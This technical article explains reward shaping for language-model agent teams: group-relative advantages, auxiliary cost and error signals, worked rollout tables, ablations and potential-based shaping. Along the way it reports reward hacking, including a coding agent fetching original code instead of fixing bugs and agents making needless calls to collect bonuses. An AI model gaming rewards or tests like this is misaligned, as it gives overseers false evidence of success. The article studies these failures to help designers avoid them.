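# Reward shaping from efficiency and error signals in multi-agent reinforcement learning

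## Training a team of agents by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward for a task to guide the learning. In teams of agents built on language models, the added terms often measure efficiency and error: how many tool calls the team made, what they cost, how long the work took and how many calls failed.

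The outcome reward is the part of the reward that depends on whether the team accomplished the task. Any other measurement that a designer includes in the reward is an auxiliary signal. Without auxiliary signals, agents may waste resources, but if the designer weights these signals badly, agents may learn to save resources by failing the task.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, because its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) determine the probability of every possible continuation of the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the prompt to the final answer, including every tool call and its result.

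Rewards can arrive at any step of a rollout. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onwards, and Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it in the usual way as a discounted sum:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. If a task has a fixed maximum number of steps, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

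Policy-gradient methods change the parameters of the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, runs the current policy, records the return that followed each action, and applies this update:

change in parameters = αγᵗ(G − b) ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The step size α is a small constant, and the baseline b is an estimate of the return to expect in that situation. Without the baseline, if all returns were positive, every update would push up the probability of the action taken, though by less for poor actions. With the baseline, an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected, and otherwise becomes less likely. Amato notes that a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged as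 long as it does not depend on the action. It is used to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates, which is high when each estimate comes from a single run.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

A common choice of baseline is a second neural network that learns to predict returns. For a large language model this is expensive, since the second network is typically about as large as the first. It is also hard to train, because usually only the last token (a word or fragment of a word) of an answer receives a score, while the network has to put a value on every token before it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on training a model to solve mathematical problems, dispensed with the second network. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each rollout then has a group-relative advantage:

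A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. The update makes every token of the rollout more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

The advantage depends on how a rollout compares with the others on its task, so the same reward can produce very different advantages. In a group of eight rollouts that receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct rollout has an advantage of about 0.38 if seven are correct, and about 2.65 if it is the only one. A success on a hard question therefore moves the policy much more than a success on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

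When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the group yields no signal because every numerator is zero. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), which trained a small model to direct larger ones, therefore first sampled eight answers to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same formula but adds a small constant to the denominator so that the division is still defined when the rewards are equal.

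### Several agents, one reward

Researchers usually model a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's formulation, this is a game with a fixed set of agents, a set of possible world states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. Their joint action and the current state determine a single reward for the whole team and the probability of each possible next state. No agent sees the state directly. Each receives its own observation, which may reveal only a small part of the state, and chooses its next action based on its own past observations and actions.

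Partial observation makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps, Amato counts about 2.6 × 10^23,517,968 possible joint policies. Practical algorithms instead improve a policy from samples. The problem would be easier if the agents could exchange messages instantly, without noise and without using resources, because sharing every observation would then be optimal and the team could behave like a single agent with many actions to choose from at each step. Messages usually do use some resources. Amato describes a variant of the model, due to Goldman and Zilberstein, that attaches a penalty to each message, and notes that a designer can include such penalties in the team's reward. A penalty for tool calls has the same form.

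When agents share a reward, each receives the same reward whether it solved the problem or hindered the others. Working out how much each agent or step contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and it becomes harder as the team grows.

Teams of language models fit this framework if we treat an agent's prompt as its observation, a complete response as its action, and the limit on the number of turns as the horizon. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) defines the game this way, with one joint reward, and includes the length of the model's context window in the definition. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent has a prompt that describes its role, and several agents may share one set of parameters or each have their own. GRPO can also be used to train teams. In MAGRPO, a multi-agent version that *Training Small LLMs as Spatial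 Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes and adapts, the group consists of joint rollouts by the whole team, and every agent learns from the same normalised advantage.

### Orchestrators, sub-agents and tools

In many language-model teams, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent carries out its part using tools such as a web search, a database query or a code interpreter. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop.

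In each round of *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator either submits a final answer or creates a sub-agent. It specifies the sub-agent's subgoal, the context it will see, the tools it may use and its budget. The sub-agent acts until it submits a result, which joins the orchestrator's record of the task, and a new round begins.

This arrangement fits the Dec-POMDP poorly because the model assumes a fixed number of agents. According to Zhang, Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 system, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Zhang cautions that nobody outside the company has reproduced these figures. In K2.5, the trained policy determines the number of sub-agents, so Zhang extends the Dec-POMDP with actions that create and remove agents.

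Training only the orchestrator makes the problem more manageable. *E³-Orch* (2026) leaves the other agents' parameters unchanged and treats those agents as part of the environment. The learning algorithm then has only one agent to train, although a single action by that agent may start a long and costly piece of work. The reward therefore includes the cost of execution and the completeness of the plans (whether they are well formed and executable) as well as performance.

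### Why designers add auxiliary signals

Outcome rewards are sparse. In *Agent Lightning*, a framework for training existing agents, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the only reward in many real tasks is a judgment of the finished work. If a rollout contains forty decisions, a single number is the only signal for correcting all forty. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) observes that a wrong early tool call may not show its effect until many turns later, and that an agent that stops too soon can produce fluent text while failing the task. Teams make the chain of decisions even longer. Zhang argues that if all the decisions in a long rollout share the final reward equally, each one's contribution becomes hard to distinguish from noise. The argument is qualitative, without a proof or a rate, but it agrees with the older concern about credit assignment in shared-reward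 games.

Auxiliary signals help here because many of them arrive while the agents are still working. A tool call returns a success or error status as soon as it finishes, and Luo and colleagues convert these statuses into intermediate rewards. Such rewards are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of whether the call was worth making.

Cost is a separate reason to shape the reward. When only correctness is rewarded, a correct answer earns the same no matter how many calls or how much time it took. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that needless calls go unpunished as long as the final answer is right. *TACO* (2026) links outcome-only training to a tendency to call tools too often, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model's average number of tool-calling turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 over such training. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues,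 2026) approximates an agent's cost as the cost of the tokens it generates plus whatever it spends on tools, memory and retries. By this measure, a failed call can cost money twice, once for the call and again for the retry.

Fewer tool calls are not always better. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of executable tool calls from below one to about one per rollout, while accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, improved. The extra calls may not have caused the improvement, but a heavy penalty on every call would have discouraged them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an agent as efficient only if its task quality remains acceptable. They compare resource use between agents with similar success rates, or success rates between agents with the same resource budget.

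Each added term also gives an agent another way to raise its score, which can lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, an agent rewarded for covering a task's required steps can make extra calls to increase the chance that some of them match. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty for calls beyond a budget.

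### Four rollouts of one task

A small example makes the design problem concrete. Suppose that a team attempts the same task four times during training:

- Rollout A reaches the correct answer with 6 tool calls, none of which fail.
- Rollout B reaches the correct answer with 12 calls, of which 3 fail.
- Rollout C gives a wrong answer after 2 calls, neither of which fails.
- Rollout D gives a wrong answer after 15 calls, of which 5 fail.

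Rollout A is the natural choice for the highest score, since it is correct and used half as many calls as B. The table applies the group-relative formula to three simple rewards: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the negative of the number of calls, and the negative of the share of failed calls. The standard deviation is that of the four rewards themselves.

| Rollout | Answer | Calls | Failure rate | Advantage from outcome | Advantage from call count | Advantage from failure rate |
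|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 6 | 0% | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.98 |
| B | correct | 12 | 25% | +1.00 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| C | wrong | 2 | 0% | −1.00 | +1.33 | +0.98 |
| D | wrong | 15 | 33% | −1.00 | −1.23 | −1.26 |

The outcome reward gives both correct rollouts the same top score, so training would reinforce B's twelve calls as strongly as A's six. Ranking by fewest calls puts C first, so an agent trained on this reward would become more likely to give up after two calls and less likely to repeat B, which solved the task. Ranking by failure rate is hardly better. C ties with A and ranks above B because an agent that attempts little has few chances to fail.

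Combining the two efficiency measures does not help either. Rollout C has fewer calls than A and the same failure rate, so no weighting that penalises both measures can rank A above C. Only the outcome favours A over C. Once the reward includes the outcome, the designer still has to decide how much higher A should score than B, and whether C deserves any credit over D for failing more efficiently.

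## Measuring the outcome and the auxiliary signals

In the example above, only the outcome reward ranked the efficient success above the quick failure. Choosing how to measure the outcome therefore comes first, because if that measurement is wrong, the efficiency terms determine the ranking of rollouts that the outcome should have separated.

### Measuring the outcome

The measurement that needs the least computation compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way on questions with short factual answers. The check takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it makes systematic errors, rejecting right answers in an unexpected form (4.67 where the stored answer is 14/3) and accepting lucky guesses. The stored answer may also be wrong.

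An answer check can also give partial credit. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that uses several diagnostic programs to read chest X-rays and report the probability p of a disease. Its main reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. When the disease is present, an answer of 0.8 receives 0.96 and an answer of 0.3 receives 0.51. This reward encourages the agent to report its uncertainty accurately.

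When a task changes a database or a program, a check can inspect the final state. For a flight booking, this means searching the database for the right reservation. For a software repair, it means running a set of tests. A state check accepts any route to the right result, regardless of how the agent words its last message. However, it misses any damage that the tests do not cover, and it does not show how the agent reached the result. He et al. found that their coding agent sometimes fetched the original source code from the internet or the version history instead of repairing the bug. A later section covers this kind of gaming.

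State checks also depend on working environments. He et al. drew their tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of 59,136 software repairs, and removed 18,033 records with no problem statement and 1,265 whose starting version of the code was missing. They also removed tasks with more than 200 tests, because one repository required over 7,000 tests to check a single result.

A language model can serve as a judge when the right answer may take many forms. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build and reuse their own tools, used a 32-billion-parameter model to mark final answers as right or wrong in its evaluation. A judge can also assess the reasoning behind an answer, whereas an exact check would mark a sound solution with one arithmetic slip as wrong. In a pilot test, *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu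 and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to count how many of five solutions to a mathematics problem took a sound approach, ignoring such slips.

A judge's verdict takes longer than an exact check, requires a model call, and may change with the wording of the prompt. The judge's consistent mistakes are more dangerous in training than its random ones, because random mistakes tend to average out over many rollouts, but an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

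Users provide the most direct evidence of whether the work was useful, but it comes late. A customer may accept an answer today and reopen the request next week, by which time training has changed the policy that produced the answer. The evidence is also noisy because patience and expectations differ between users, and many dissatisfied users never respond. Group-relative training also requires scores for several rollouts of the same task, while a real user normally sees only one. Simulated users remove the delay, but they can't supply a real customer's later experience. *Synthesize and Reward* evaluated its agents partly on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer.

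### Rewarding an earlier step by its result

A team's final result can also be used to score one agent's intermediate step. Wang and colleagues did this with two agents that solve math problems, a reasoner and a helper. The reasoner works on the problem and may write Python code, which a separate program runs. The helper reads the code and its output and explains both in two sentences. The reasoner then reads the explanation and finishes the solution.

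Wang and colleagues have no reference explanations to compare against, so they score each explanation by the reasoner's final answer. The explanation earns 1 if that answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the reasoner writes three partial solutions, each ending at its last tool call. The helper writes three explanations for each partial solution, and the reasoner completes the solution once from each explanation.

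Three completions of the same partial solution are identical before the helper's explanation, so their scores can differ only because of the explanation or chance in the completion. If one explanation leads to a correct answer and the other two do not, the group-relative formula gives the successful one an advantage of about +1.41 and each of the others about −0.71. Chance matters a good deal because a single completion can go wrong even after a good explanation.

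Taken literally, the published formula gives the reasoner no learning signal. It assigns each partial solution the average of its three advantages, but advantages measure distance from the group's mean, so their average is always zero (in this example, 1.41 − 0.71 − 0.71, apart from rounding). Averaging the raw rewards and comparing those averages across the three partial solutions would avoid this.

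The reported results do not show clearly whether the method works. Wang and colleagues report average accuracies of 55.9% for the trained team, 52.6% for the same team before training and 50.0% for the best single model. But the five benchmark scores in the same table average 43.5%, 45.4% and 46.0% respectively, which reverses the ranking. Training raised the team's scores on the two large benchmarks, from 74.4% to 77.6% on MATH-500 and from 47.0% to 49.0% on OlympiadBench. It lowered them on three small competition sets, where each difference amounts to one or two problems.

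### What the auxiliary signals record

Most auxiliary signals come from logs that developers already keep for debugging. Luo and colleagues collect them with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software. Each record holds the name and version of the model or tool, its input and its output. In the later version of the framework, He and colleagues place a relay between the agent and the model. The relay records the tokens of every prompt and response and groups them by rollout. It does not record tool execution, because tools run in the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts and executes its tool calls. A designer who wants tool timings or error codes has to log them in the harness.

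Each signal stands for something the designer cares about, and each can move when the quality of the work has not changed.

| Signal | How to log it | What it stands for | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call count | Count the tool calls in the trace | Effort, and load on the tools | Several lookups bundled into one call; automatic retries |
| Money | Multiply tokens and tool calls by their prices | Operating cost | Price changes, discounts, cached results |
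| Tokens | Add prompt and response tokens over all model calls | Computation by the model | A different tokenizer; a longer standing instruction |
| Wall-clock time | Subtract the start time from the end time | How long the user waits | Server load, queues, faster hardware |
| Failed calls | Read the return status or error message | Mistakes in using tools | Outages; how a tool reports an empty result |
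| Repeated calls | Compare tool names and arguments with earlier calls | Forgetting, or going in circles | Checking for an update; two sub-agents that need the same page |

A call count needs a consistent unit. *Synthesize and Reward* counts individual calls in both the rollout and the reference solution, so three parallel calls count as three in each. If it counted steps in the reference solution instead, those three calls would count as one, and an agent that made the same calls would appear to have made two too many.

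Automatic retries complicate the count. When a network failure interrupts a request to the model, the harness may send it again, leaving two requests with the same prompt in the log. He and colleagues keep only the last one for training, which is sensible because the agent acted on the last response. But the provider may have charged for both, so a cost measurement should use the log from before the duplicates were removed.

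If the price of a search doubles during a training run, the penalty on each search doubles too, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Logging quantities and applying one fixed price list keeps the reward comparable over the run. Token counts can also differ between agents that make the same decisions. An agent that resends its whole history with every call can use far more prompt tokens than one whose harness summarises the history.

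Wall-clock time is especially unreliable during training. He and colleagues use the same processors to generate the model's responses during rollouts and to update the model. When an update begins, the relay holds back new requests until it ends. The harness can't detect this pause, so a timer there would count all of it as agent latency. Counting the steps that must run one after another, a measure explained in a later section, avoids this problem.

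An error count misses tools that fail without reporting an error. The diagnostic programs that Gan and colleagues studied sometimes return well-formed but wrong answers, and these calls look successful in the log. Because different programs are wrong about different patients, consulting a second program about the same X-ray can correct the first. A detector of repeated calls should therefore compare the tool as well as its input, or it will count the second call as waste.

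### Errors by the agent and errors by the environment

In the earlier example, rollout B solved the task with 12 calls, of which 3 failed. If those calls failed because the agent left out a required argument, it learns from a penalty to include the argument. If they failed because the search server timed out, the calls themselves were correct, and the agent can avoid the penalty only by using the server less.

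The expected charge per call is

c(p + q)

where c is the penalty for a failed call, p is the probability that the agent makes an error and q is the probability that the environment fails. Better calls reduce p but leave q unchanged. Even an agent that never makes a mistake pays cq on average for every call, so training will discourage any call that adds less than cq to the expected outcome reward.

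Suppose that a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 54%, timeouts included, and that a correct answer gives a reward of 1. If 25% of searches time out and each timeout carries a penalty of 0.2, searching adds 0.04 to the expected reward through better accuracy and subtracts 0.05 through timeouts. The agent therefore gets more reward by never searching, even though searching makes it more accurate.

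Shrinking the penalty does not always weaken its effect, because group-relative training rescales the rewards. If one of four correct rollouts meets a timeout, its advantage is −1.73 and the others each get +0.58, whether the penalty is 0.2 or 0.002, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Rollouts that call the server more often meet more timeouts, so over many groups training discourages calling it. This follows from the formula, but neither *Synthesize and Reward* nor Gan and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty for environment errors, so the strength of the effect in practice remains unknown.

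Gan and colleagues set the main reward to zero if no valid tool response arrives, whatever the reason. A rollout that uses no tools also earns zero, so the agent cannot gain by avoiding them. The side effect is that when every tool is down, a correct diagnosis earns no more from the main reward than a wrong one.

The harness can start separating the two kinds of error before it sends a call, by comparing the call with the tool's published schema, which lists the arguments and their types. An unknown tool name, a missing argument or a wrong type is the agent's error. If a valid call then fails because of a refused connection or a server fault, the harness can retry it without counting the failure against the agent. Luo and colleagues' software detects crashes and hanging tool calls, then retries the task or passes it to another copy of the agent. They note that such failures can be much more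 frequent in training than in ordinary use, because an agent in training tries unusual actions.

Some failures do not fit neatly into either category. A bank transfer may fail because the account holds too little money. The call is well formed and the bank's server is working, but the agent could have checked the balance first. A timeout can also be the agent's fault, for example if it submits a program that never ends. Rerunning the call in a fresh copy of the environment helps identify the cause. If it fails again, the problem is more likely to be in the call than in the environment.

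Whole tasks can be broken too. If the starting code for a software repair is missing, every rollout fails and receives an outcome reward of zero. The outcome reward alone would then give no learning signal, but with an efficiency term added, differences in call count become the only signal, and training favours the rollout in which the agents gave up soonest. Removing broken tasks therefore matters more once the reward includes auxiliary signals.

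### Agent Lightning and automatic step rewards

Agent Lightning (Luo et al.) uses Automatic Intermediate Rewarding to turn tool statuses into step rewards. The software that runs the agents already records each tool call, so a developer only has to write a rule that assigns it a reward, rather than label the steps by hand.

The original training algorithm makes little use of the step-by-step detail because it adds up all the rewards in a rollout and assigns the total to every action. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each of two successful tool calls, while a third call fails. Training credits all three calls with the total of 1.2, including the one that failed. The bonuses still help to distinguish this rollout from others, but they no longer show which calls earned them. Luo and colleagues leave finer credit assignment to future work.

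Their experiments do not test the mechanism. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks:

- Answering questions from a database. Three agents share the model, training adjusts two of them, and the reward depends only on the final answer.
- Answering questions with documents from Wikipedia. The reward is 0.9 times a correctness score plus 0.1 times a score for following the output format.
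- Solving mathematics problems with a calculator. The reward depends only on the final answer.

The reward rose during training on all three tasks. This supports the claim that the framework can train agents built with different software, but no run used tool statuses as rewards.

Feng and colleagues do include such rewards in training. Their agent earns step rewards for tool calls that run successfully and return valid output, plans that the software can parse, and new tools in the required format. They compare steps that used the same tool across different rollouts, which ties the credit more closely to the call that earned it. They also warn that basic step rewards are open to reward hacking and often don't reliably reflect the quality of the reasoning. Their formula adds the step rewards to the outcome reward, so at 0.1 per successful call, ten trivial calls would earn as much as a correct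 answer.

Agent Lightning 1.0, which He and colleagues described in August 2026, is a complete rewrite in about 3,500 lines of code. The agent typically reports one reward at the end of a rollout, and the paper does not mention Automatic Intermediate Rewarding. Developers can still log their own events, such as tool statuses, and could build step rewards from them.

The new version focuses on a different measurement problem. One rollout can now produce several training samples, because the harness splits the record when it starts a sub-agent or summarises the history. Rollouts in the coding experiments produced 2.4 samples on average. Suppose one rollout earns a reward of 1 and splits into three samples, while another earns 0 and stays whole. The average reward is 0.5 over rollouts but 0.75 over samples, so a baseline computed over samples would depend on how the harness split the record.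 He and colleagues therefore compute the baseline over rollouts and give each rollout equal weight in the update.

In tests of the two changes on the coding agent, the original method reached a validation reward of 35.0%. Changing only the baseline lowered this to 33.1%, while making both changes raised it to 38.2%. The agent trained with both changes improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. This gain came from an outcome reward alone, so progress on long tasks does not require auxiliary signals.

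### A reward with five parts

*Synthesize and Reward* offers a more complete test of auxiliary signals, because it trains with five measurements and then removes them one at a time. The agents work with 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop, which together offer 343 tools. A larger model generated the training tasks by holding conversations with these services, and its tool calls became the reference solution for each task. The reward compares the agent's calls with that reference:

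- Validity grades each call on three equally weighted tests: the tool exists, the required arguments are present with the right types, and the call runs without error. A call that passes only the first test earns about 0.33, and one that passes the first two earns about 0.66. The score is the average over all the agent's calls.
- Coverage is the share of reference steps that the agent completed in an acceptable order. A call matches a step if it uses the same tool and includes all the reference arguments, whatever their values. It earns credit only if the steps it depends on came earlier.
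- Efficiency is a penalty for calls beyond a budget.
- The tool-name score is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference.
- The argument-value score is the share of argument values that agree with the reference, averaged over the matched calls.

The efficiency penalty works with a reference budget, an estimate of how many calls the task needs. If the reference solution has n calls, the budget B and the penalty are:

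B = n + n/2, rounded up

penalty = −0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B

If the task in the earlier example had a 4-call reference, its budget would be 6 calls. Rollout A (6 calls) would receive no penalty, B (12 calls) would receive −0.5, and D (15 calls) would receive −0.75. Rollout C, which gave up after 2 calls, would also receive no penalty, but it would gain no advantage over A, whereas a plain call count ranked it first. A later section covers other ways of setting a budget.

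The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 each for validity and coverage, 0.15 for efficiency, 0.2 for tool names and 0.1 for argument values. A perfect rollout earns 1.3. For tasks that need no tools, a separate rule gives 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any.

Two invented rollouts of a 4-call task show how the weights interact. The thorough rollout completes all four steps in 8 calls. One of its calls fails when it runs, two use tools outside the reference, and one matched call has half its argument values wrong. The incomplete rollout makes the first three reference calls perfectly and then stops.

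| Part | Weight | Thorough rollout: score | Contribution | Incomplete rollout: score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | 0.958 | 0.479 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | −0.167 | −0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tool names | 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Argument values | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 1.192 | | 1.175 |

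The totals are almost equal, although the incomplete rollout may have left out the most important step, such as the payment. The reward has no term for task success, so a missing final step lowers it only by that step's share of coverage, and a few untidy calls in the complete rollout can lower its reward by nearly as much. The tool-name score also penalizes extra calls. In the table, the two calls to tools outside the reference reduce the reward by 0.05 through this score, twice the efficiency penalty.

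Comparing calls with a reference can also score an agent too low. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route loses coverage, even if its route is shorter. The references come from a model and can contain mistakes. *Synthesize and Reward* reran each conversation on freshly reset services and discarded those with an error rate above 30%, so the remaining conversations may still contain some failed calls.

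All four trained models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, improved on three outside benchmarks: BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests sequences of tool calls; τ²-bench; and T-Eval, which tests skills such as planning and choosing tools. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 10.2 points on BFCL, 3.5 to 6.8 on τ²-bench and 1.5 to 6.5 on T-Eval. Training the same models to imitate the reference conversations did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and lowered three of the four τ²-bench scores below those of the untrained models, so the data alone do not explain the improvement.

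*Synthesize and Reward* tested which parts of the reward mattered by retraining the smallest model with one part removed at a time. Another run kept all five parts but set the budget equal to the number of reference calls, with no allowance for extra calls.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
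| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Budget with no allowance | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

In this experiment, an efficiency penalty with a tight budget lowered scores more than removing the penalty did. The tight budget lowered the three scores by a total of 9.3 points, while removing the penalty lowered them by a little under 6. A likely reason is that agents sometimes need an extra call to look something up, and a budget with no allowance for one discourages it.

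The parts also affect different skills. Without the argument-value score, the model did slightly better on BFCL but lost about 4 points on τ²-bench. Without validity, it lost about 5 points on BFCL and gained 2 on τ²-bench. Testing on only one benchmark could therefore mislead a designer about which signals to keep.

These differences are only suggestive, because the ablations cover one model and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. In a separate test, a different model generated the training tasks, and the same 4-billion-parameter model then scored 6.4 points lower on BFCL. The paper describes these results as within noise. By that standard, the 6.6-point loss from the tight budget on the same benchmark could also be noise.

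## Deciding whether a signal is part of the goal or only an aid to learning

The five-part reward in *Synthesize and Reward* contains measurements that a designer may want for different reasons. Fewer calls save money, so a company may accept a slightly lower success rate for a much smaller bill. A call with the right argument types is worth nothing by itself, but rewarding it makes sense early in training, when the agent rarely finishes a task and needs feedback along the way.

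The call count in this example is part of the goal, so its reward term should change which policy is best, while the term for the validity score should not, because that score is only an aid to learning. To decide which kind a signal is, a designer can imagine two teams that succeed equally often and ask whether the one with the better score on that signal is preferable.

The simulated factory in *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) has penalties of both kinds. Up to eight agents learn to carry items between machines on a five-by-five grid, and they are penalised for using the wrong machine, leaving the marked paths, colliding, and moving during an emergency signal. The first three only waste time, because a wrong machine leaves the item unchanged and an agent that tries to leave the path or enter a full cell stays where it is. The fastest policy avoids these actions even without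 a penalty, so penalising them can at most help agents learn to avoid them sooner. Ignoring the emergency signal, however, gets the items finished faster, so a designer who wants the agents to stop has to make stopping part of the goal.

A reward meant only to aid learning can accidentally become the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave an extra reward to an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a target, and the agent learned to ride in a loop that collected it repeatedly. Similarly, a bonus for every successful tool call can lead an agent to repeat calls just to collect the bonus.

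### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this type to the form of the added reward, and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as an estimate of how close the task is to completion. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

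F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that a team has to find a customer's record, check it and submit an answer. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the team has the record, 0.4 once it has checked the record, and 0 again when the task ends. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the record | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
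| Check the record | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Submit the answer | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The team receives shaping rewards before the outcome is known, and the last step subtracts their total. If the team discards the record and finds it again, it loses 0.2 and then regains 0.2. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021) point out in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ = 1, the shaping rewards along any path that returns to the same state sum to zero, so the team gains nothing by repeating the path. With a plain bonus of 0.2 for finding a record, the team would collect another 0.2 each time it discarded the record and found it again.

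The proof adds up the discounted extra rewards over a rollout of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, which is called telescoping. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

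The same sum works from any point in the rollout. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, its value with shaping is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shift doesn't depend on the action, so the order of the actions stays the same.

Shaping can still speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this equivalence for learners that keep a running estimate of Q for every action. Shaping the reward with a fixed potential leads to the same updates as using the potential as the starting value of those estimates, so the potential serves as a first guess that experience corrects.

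A good first choice of potential is the return that the agent could expect from each state under the best policy. With exactly that potential, an agent could choose its best action from the next reward alone. A designer doesn't know this function in advance but can approximate it. If a useful search raises a team's estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the team immediately receives a shaping reward of 0.2. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

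### Several agents

In a team, each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Each agent may have its own potential, so an orchestrator and its sub-agents can receive different shaping rewards.

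Lu and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in a limited sense, since any extra reward of another form may change the equilibria of some game. Their example uses only three states. An agent can go directly from the first state to the last, or take a detour through the middle one. If the direct route gives a reward of 0.1 and the detour gives none, the direct route is the agent's best choice. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for visiting the middle state would make the detour the best choice instead.

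If the direct route had earned 0.5, the same bonus would have done no harm. "Necessary" therefore means no other form is safe in every game, and Ng and colleagues qualify their single-agent result in the same way. A designer who knows the task well can sometimes use a simpler bonus safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task.

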